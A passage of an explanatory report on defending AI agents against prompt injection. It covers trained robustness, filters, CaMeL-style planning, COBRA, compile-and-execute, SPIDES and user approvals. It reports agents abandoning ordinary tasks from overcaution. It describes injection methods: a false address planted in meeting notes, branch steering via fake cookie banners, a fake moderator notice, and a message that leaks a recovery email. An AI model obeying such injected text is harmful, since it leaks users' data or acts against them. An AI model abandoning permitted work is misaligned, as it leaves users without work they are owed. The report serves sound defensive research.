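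Agents trained with PIPETTE were hijacked in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average across five kinds of standard attack. The rate was as high as 10% against attackers that could rewrite their text about 250 times per task. The two figures come from different sets of models and tasks, so the difference may not be due only to the rewriting. One model, Llama-8B, was used in both tests, and its rate rose from 0.43% to at most 2.5%, which is one task in 40.

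The 10% was for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The same attacker hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks before the training and on four afterwards. But the attacker ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers accept that an attacker with more resources may get through more often.

### What filters cost the user

A useful defence has to let the agent finish the user's task, which is harder than refusing a user's harmful request. If an attacker plants a sentence in an email, the agent has to ignore that sentence and still use the rest of the email.

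Many filters cannot separate injected instructions from the content around them. When PromptGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or suspicious, flagged an email or document, the agent lost all of it. In tests by He and colleagues, attacks imitated the markers that separate parts of a conversation. With no defence, Qwen3-4B was hijacked in 46.19% of attempts and finished the user's task in 31.90%. With PromptGuard, it was hijacked in only 0.24% but finished the task in 16.19%. The PIPETTE version was hijacked slightly more often than with PromptGuard, in 1.43% of attempts, but finished the task in 58.10%.

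In those tests the alarm was correct, but the user's task still wasn't completed. False alarms also disrupt tasks when there is no attack, though how much can depend on the model. On 97 ordinary tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 60 without PromptGuard and 62 with it, while Llama-8B dropped from 39 to 31 when the filter was added.

Training can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes if it makes the agent too cautious. Llama-8B completed only 15 of the 97 tasks after the researchers trained it to copy recorded safe behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks. They suggest that a model trained this way may start to abandon tasks whenever it reads harmless text phrased like a command, which is common in ordinary email. The full PIPETTE training avoided this loss, with 40 tasks completed compared with 39 before training.

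False alarms would matter even more on the open web, where attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight of every million pages they crawled. A filter that caught all eight but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every eight correct ones. If each alarm made the agent stop or check with the user, users would soon want the filter turned off. This is presumably why ServiceNow advises companies to study their logs before they turn on blocking.

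Developers can reduce the problem by combining a filter with other measures, so that the filter does not have to be as sensitive. OpenAI lists monitoring that blocks injection attempts, link checks, a sandbox, confirmations before important actions, and a mode where the user watches the agent work. Some of these limit what the agent can do even when the filter misses an attack.

If a filter discards everything it flags, attackers can also use it to hide genuine content. A dishonest seller who cannot delete a bad review could post a reply to it containing an obvious injection. If the filter discarded the whole page, the shopper's agent would never read the review. Removing only the suspicious passage would prevent this, provided the filter can identify where the passage begins and ends.

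## Permission systems that do not rely on the model's judgement

Training and filters have made hijacking much rarer, but both depend on a model to recognise an attack. Permission systems are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail, and they use ordinary code to limit what the agent can do when that happens. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

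### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

As described earlier, CaMeL's planning model writes a program from the user's request alone, so untrusted text cannot add a step to it. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and extracts values such as a client's name. Willison had proposed this division in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two further parts:

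- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
- Policies are short pieces of code that the interpreter runs before a tool call. A policy receives the tool's name, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

The tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique developed in the 1970s. It labels data by source and secrecy and blocks actions that would combine the labels in forbidden ways. Anything the software derives from the data inherits its labels, so an address that a model extracts from an untrusted email is also untrusted.

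The tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name, which is short for "capabilities for machine learning". They describe a piece of data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which gave a program permission to use a file.

### A document for Bob and a false address

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with an example from the original paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Suppose an attacker has put a false address for Bob in the notes. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

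1. The planning model writes a program with five steps: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags the text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the attacker's address. The attacker has fooled it, but the program accepts only an email address at this point, so the model cannot return a new instruction. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the notes.
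4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has its own tag listing who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the email, a policy checks the recipient. The address came from an untrusted source and is not one the user has approved, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

Willison's original design would have sent the document to the attacker, because it had the two models but no tags to mark the address as untrusted when the program used it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reproduces a similar case in a small formal programming language, where the recipient's address stays tagged as untrusted until the policy check.

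The tag records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. If the notes had contained Bob's real address, it would have had the same tag, and the system would have asked the user the same question. An address book maintained by the user would avoid many of these questions.

The attacker could also have changed the document's name to that of another document. If Bob was allowed to read that one, a policy that checked only recipients and readers would let the agent send it to him instead.

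### How many tasks CaMeL completes

The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. A revised version reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. By that measure, the protection prevents the agent from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

*SecureClaw* (2026), by a rival team, reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The team's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The team had a reason to prefer its own system, and it had adapted CaMeL's published code to fit its test, which may have hurt performance. Still, the difference between 77% and 30% suggests that CaMeL's usefulness depends heavily on how a developer sets it up. The two papers' security results are much closer. In the SecureClaw test, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL.

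Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that each policy applies to only one tool call at a time, so it cannot easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL may also run most of a long plan before blocking a forbidden last step. Their addition, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs and shows the planning model how the plan could break a rule. The check has to simplify loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

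### Why a browser is harder to plan for

AgentDojo's tools have fixed functions. A call to the email tool always sends an email, so the planning model can include it without reading the mailbox. A browser agent mostly clicks, types and scrolls. The same click might open a product page, confirm a purchase or delete an account, depending on what is on the screen, which CaMeL does not show to its planning model.

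*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes a program with a branch for every situation it can predict. For example, the program may check for a cookie banner and close it if there is one. A quarantined model processes the screen to carry out the check and find where to click.

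Plans for computer use are much longer, averaging 41 calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. About half of each computer-use plan consisted of fallbacks that did not run.

The planned agent also completed far fewer tasks. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent had completed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the planned agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. Retrying is little help when the task is to make a payment. The planned agent also used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended one.

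### Steering a plan without changing it

An attacker can also exploit branches in the plan, because the content shown to the quarantined model determines which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, they put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing cookie banners, so the attacker did not need to add one. The program used the quarantined model to locate the banner and clicked on the advertisement, which led to the attacker's website.

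The researchers tried to detect such attacks by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code. This worked on simple advertisements but failed on more flexible ones, where the attacker could also change the code that identified them as advertisements. Asking another model to confirm each click did not stop an attack that used an image with subtly altered pixels.

*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a similar attack on the same system. A user wanted to upvote a forum post, and the program used the quarantined model to find the upvote button. An attacker's text, disguised as a moderator's notice, led the model to return the position of the downvote button on a different post, and the program clicked it.

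*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well a fixed plan protects an agent against such attacks. They succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against one following a fixed plan. The researchers had designed the attacks to exploit a weakness in fixed plans, so these figures do not mean that planning is useless. In a separate test, a fixed plan stopped all 51 attacks that tried to give the agent new instructions.

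The result is still a serious criticism of planned computer use. CaMeL guarantees that an attacker can't add an action, but this guarantee offers much less protection when the action is a click that could do almost anything. Piet and colleagues make the same objection to the design by Foerster and colleagues. Multi-CaMeL, the version for several agents, also lets untrusted data choose between planned branches, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge.

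### Controlling what a click can do

CaMeL's original policies could stop the false address because the interpreter could identify the action as sending an email before running it. To protect a browser agent in the same way, a system has to determine what a click will do. Researchers have proposed checking the request the click produces, replacing the click with a named function, and labelling the page.

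#### Limits on each branch

COBRA, proposed by Zingrillo and colleagues, keeps the plan but attaches limits to every branch before the agent sees a page. The limits specify which websites the branch may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. Ordinary software then checks each web request or MCP call before it leaves the computer. The software checks what a click does, regardless of what the agent thought it was clicking on.

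Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site similar to GitHub. COBRA allows the agent to read issues and post comments. If an attacker's text gets the agent to try to add a key that would give the attacker access to the project's code, COBRA blocks the request. It can do this only if it has a description of GitLab's operations that the user has approved. Without one, it can check only that the request goes to GitLab.

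None of the 199 attacks in the researchers' own test got past COBRA. It completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as a planned agent without these limits. However, the researchers assume that an attacker knows how COBRA works but cannot adapt the attack to the particular plan. One of the researchers works for AI Sequrity Company, a security business that also employs one of the multi-CaMeL researchers.

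COBRA still has the basic weakness of planning without seeing the screen. In a broader test with five attempts per task, an ordinary agent using Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 tasks, while COBRA with the same model completed 38.8%. A smaller model completed more tasks with COBRA (36.8%) than alone (23.5%), because GPT-5 wrote its plans.

Some attacks are also not visible in the request. When a shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the total price from the screen, where it could pick up a false price from an advertisement. COBRA also cannot tell a polite comment from an offensive one, and it does not check programs that send email directly or write to local files.

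#### Named functions instead of clicks

Piet and colleagues argue that web agents should not click by default. In their May 2026 proposal, called compile-and-execute, a website offers functions with fixed meanings, such as searching the catalogue or adding an item to the basket. A model writes a complete program from these functions before it reads anything on the site, and ordinary software runs the program. If the program needs to interpret text, such as a review, it can pass the text to a quarantined model, whose output must fit a set format.

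Nothing on a page can add an action to the program, but an attacker may still corrupt a value the program uses. For example, if a program uses a quarantined model to check whether a proposed code change is sound and approves any change that passes, the attacker only needs to fool that model. Programs that do not use a model while they run avoid this problem.

The researchers reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, a set of tests on imitation websites, to find out how many would suit this design. They judged that an agent could complete 699 of them (81%) with a fixed program and no model at run time. The other 161 would need a quarantined model, and none would require a new plan halfway through. But the researchers made these judgements by hand and assumed that every website had a complete set of functions. They did not build or run an agent, so they have no measured results for security, completed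 tasks or cost.

Current websites are far from meeting that assumption. WebArena's forum offers 16 functions, enough for only 33% of its tasks. WebMCP, Chrome's system for websites to offer tools to agents, could help if sites adopt it. Developers can also write the functions themselves, but must update them when the site changes. If they use a model to write functions from live pages, an attacker's comment on one of those pages could poison a function that many later programs use.

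A fixed program also handles unexpected situations badly. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who misspells "furniture". An ordinary agent would see that the search found nothing and correct the spelling, while a fixed program might stop. They suggest the program could ask the user or, with the user's permission, hand the task to an ordinary agent with fewer powers.

#### Labels on the page

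Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe *SPIDES* as information-flow control for browser agents. It lets the agent plan as it goes, but controls what the agent sees and what it can do afterwards. Most of the team work at Microsoft, which makes a browser agent, but they have published the code.

In SPIDES, the user lists the websites whose operators they trust, and those operators label parts of their pages. One label marks whether the operator vouches for the content, and another lists the websites that may receive it. On a shop's page, the price would be trusted and public, a customer's review would be untrusted, and the user's saved card would be private to the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything on an unlisted site as untrusted and public.

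The agent sees the price, but SPIDES replaces the review and the card details with placeholders. The agent can pass a placeholder to a quarantined model or put it in a form without reading what it stands for. It can also ask to see the text. Once it has read the review, SPIDES treats everything the agent decides as influenced by untrusted text. It then applies these rules:

- The agent can always look at a page.
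- It can click, open pages and submit forms on a trusted site only if untrusted text has not influenced the action.
- It can fill in a form without submitting it, or act on an untrusted site, if untrusted text has not influenced the action or if the data is allowed to go to that site.
- It can never run code on a page.

If an action breaks one of the first three rules, SPIDES prompts the user for approval. The last rule would have blocked the JavaScript tool that Zenity used in its attack on Claude in Chrome.

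SPIDES can catch attacks within a single website, which the same-origin policy does not address. In one test, an attacker used a direct message on a social network to tell the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard, the system described earlier that tracks data between sites, did not ask for approval, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked it every time. Even if the agent read the message and typed the address into the profile, it could not save the change without approval.

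SPIDES can also interrupt the user less often than SOPGuard when data moves between sites for a good reason. In one task, the agent had to look up a product's price on another website. SOPGuard prompted the user for approval in all 25 runs, and SPIDES did so in four.

Zverev and colleagues used five models to run 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks on 28 imitation websites that they had built and labelled. To simulate the worst case, the test software made the main model take the actions the attacker wanted as soon as the attacker's instructions reached it. SPIDES stopped every attack, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model.

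With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent completed about 91% of the tasks without protection and 86% with SPIDES. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES raised the completion rate from about 58% to 67%. The unprotected Claude agent had often stopped because Anthropic's safety filters reacted to login details and phishing messages, which SPIDES kept from the main model.

| | SPIDES | Compile-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
| What controls the agent | Labels on pages and rules for each browser action | A program fixed before the agent reads the site |
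| Guarantee | Without approval, untrusted text cannot influence a consequential action or send private data to an unauthorised site | Text on a page cannot add an action |
| Main assumptions | Sites label their pages correctly, and the user judges every request correctly | Sites have complete, trustworthy functions, and the steps can be planned in advance |
| Attacks that succeeded | None of 56 | Not measured |
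| Tasks completed | 67% to 86%, depending on the model | All 860 judged possible, but no agent tested |
| Cost per task | $0.37 to $1.42, about twice the cost without protection | Not measured |

Piet and colleagues doubt that labels can work well on the web, because so many tasks require an agent to read untrusted text that everything it does will soon count as influenced by that text. SPIDES partly addresses this problem by keeping text hidden until the agent needs it. On the 15 tasks where the agent's next step depended on hidden or untrusted data, SPIDES completed at least 92% with every model. But the SPIDES researchers approved every request in these tests, and an agent that has read a review will need approval for many of its later actions.

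SPIDES has better evidence behind it and protects against corrupted values as well as added actions, but compile-and-execute would need less from the user. Both depend on website owners doing extra work for agents, and a shop that earns money from advertisements may not want to help agents avoid them.

### Simpler limits in products

Companies can limit an agent without tracking every value or asking websites for help.

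#### Restricting websites

Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome keeps one list of sites that its agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate check decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. This check does not receive web page content, so an attacker can't use a page to argue for adding a site to either list.

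This kind of limit would probably have stopped Atlas from going to WhatsApp during a newsletter sign-up. It helps much less when the attacker's text and the target are on the same site. When Zingrillo and colleagues limited an agent only by website, they blocked all five attacks that went to another site, but all 14 attacks within the same site succeeded. Blocking those 14 required a description of what each request would do.

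#### Limiting outgoing requests

A company can also limit what an agent sends. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a prototype the two built at eBay. It has a list of permitted sites and distinguishes requests that read data from requests that change it. If the user has asked only for a summary of a support ticket, the agent cannot post or delete anything, whatever the model outputs.

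The prototype also includes two filters. The one on the user's computer missed 86.9% of attacks that relied on persuasive wording rather than hidden text. With the second filter and the limits on requests added, fewer than 1% of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Lan and Kaul tested their own system, and the combined figure doesn't show how much the limits contributed.

Even a read-only request can carry data in its URL, so these limits work best when the list of permitted sites is short and excludes sites where the attacker can see incoming requests.

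#### Sandboxes

A sandbox like the one that stopped AgentWorm would also keep a hijacked agent from reading a password file elsewhere on the computer. But it does not protect online accounts that the agent can use from inside the sandbox. If the user signs in to Gmail in a sandboxed browser, a hijacked agent can still delete their email.

Sandboxes and checks on web requests therefore complement each other. A sandbox can prevent an agent from writing to a local file, which COBRA cannot detect, but a sandbox will not detect an unauthorised purchase.

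#### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two helps a designer decide which of these controls an agent needs. The agent that sends Bob a document has all three properties in the rule because it reads untrusted notes, can access private files and can send email. It therefore needs human approval or another reliable check, which could be a CaMeL policy that allows emails only to known addresses.

The rule is much easier to apply than CaMeL or SPIDES, because a designer can check an agent's permissions before building anything. It is also cruder, because it treats an agent that sends one approved report a day the same as one that can email anyone at any time, although the second is far more dangerous.

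### How often people approve without checking

Most of these systems ask the user when the software can't decide, so their protection depends partly on how carefully people answer. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task. A user who gave it 20 such tasks a day would answer about 37 requests, nearly all of them harmless. Zverev and colleagues assumed that the user refuses every request an attacker has influenced and approves all others. They did not test it with real people, so the share of attacks that SPIDES would stop for an inattentive user is unknown.

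Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests deserve approval, so this does not prove that users failed to check them. But someone who approves almost every request gets little practice at spotting a bad one.

Browser warnings are a closer test, because they appear when the browser has found a possible danger. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to millions of them. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users, but the size of the gap suggests that a warning's design matters. The study is old, and clicking through a warning is sometimes reasonable, so these rates are only a rough guide to how people will treat agents' requests.

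As with the redirected email in Invariant's test, a request to send Bob the document would have to show the recipient's full address. It could also show that the address came from the meeting notes instead of the address book, which CaMeL's tags already record. It would take a test with real users to find out whether they notice the false address.
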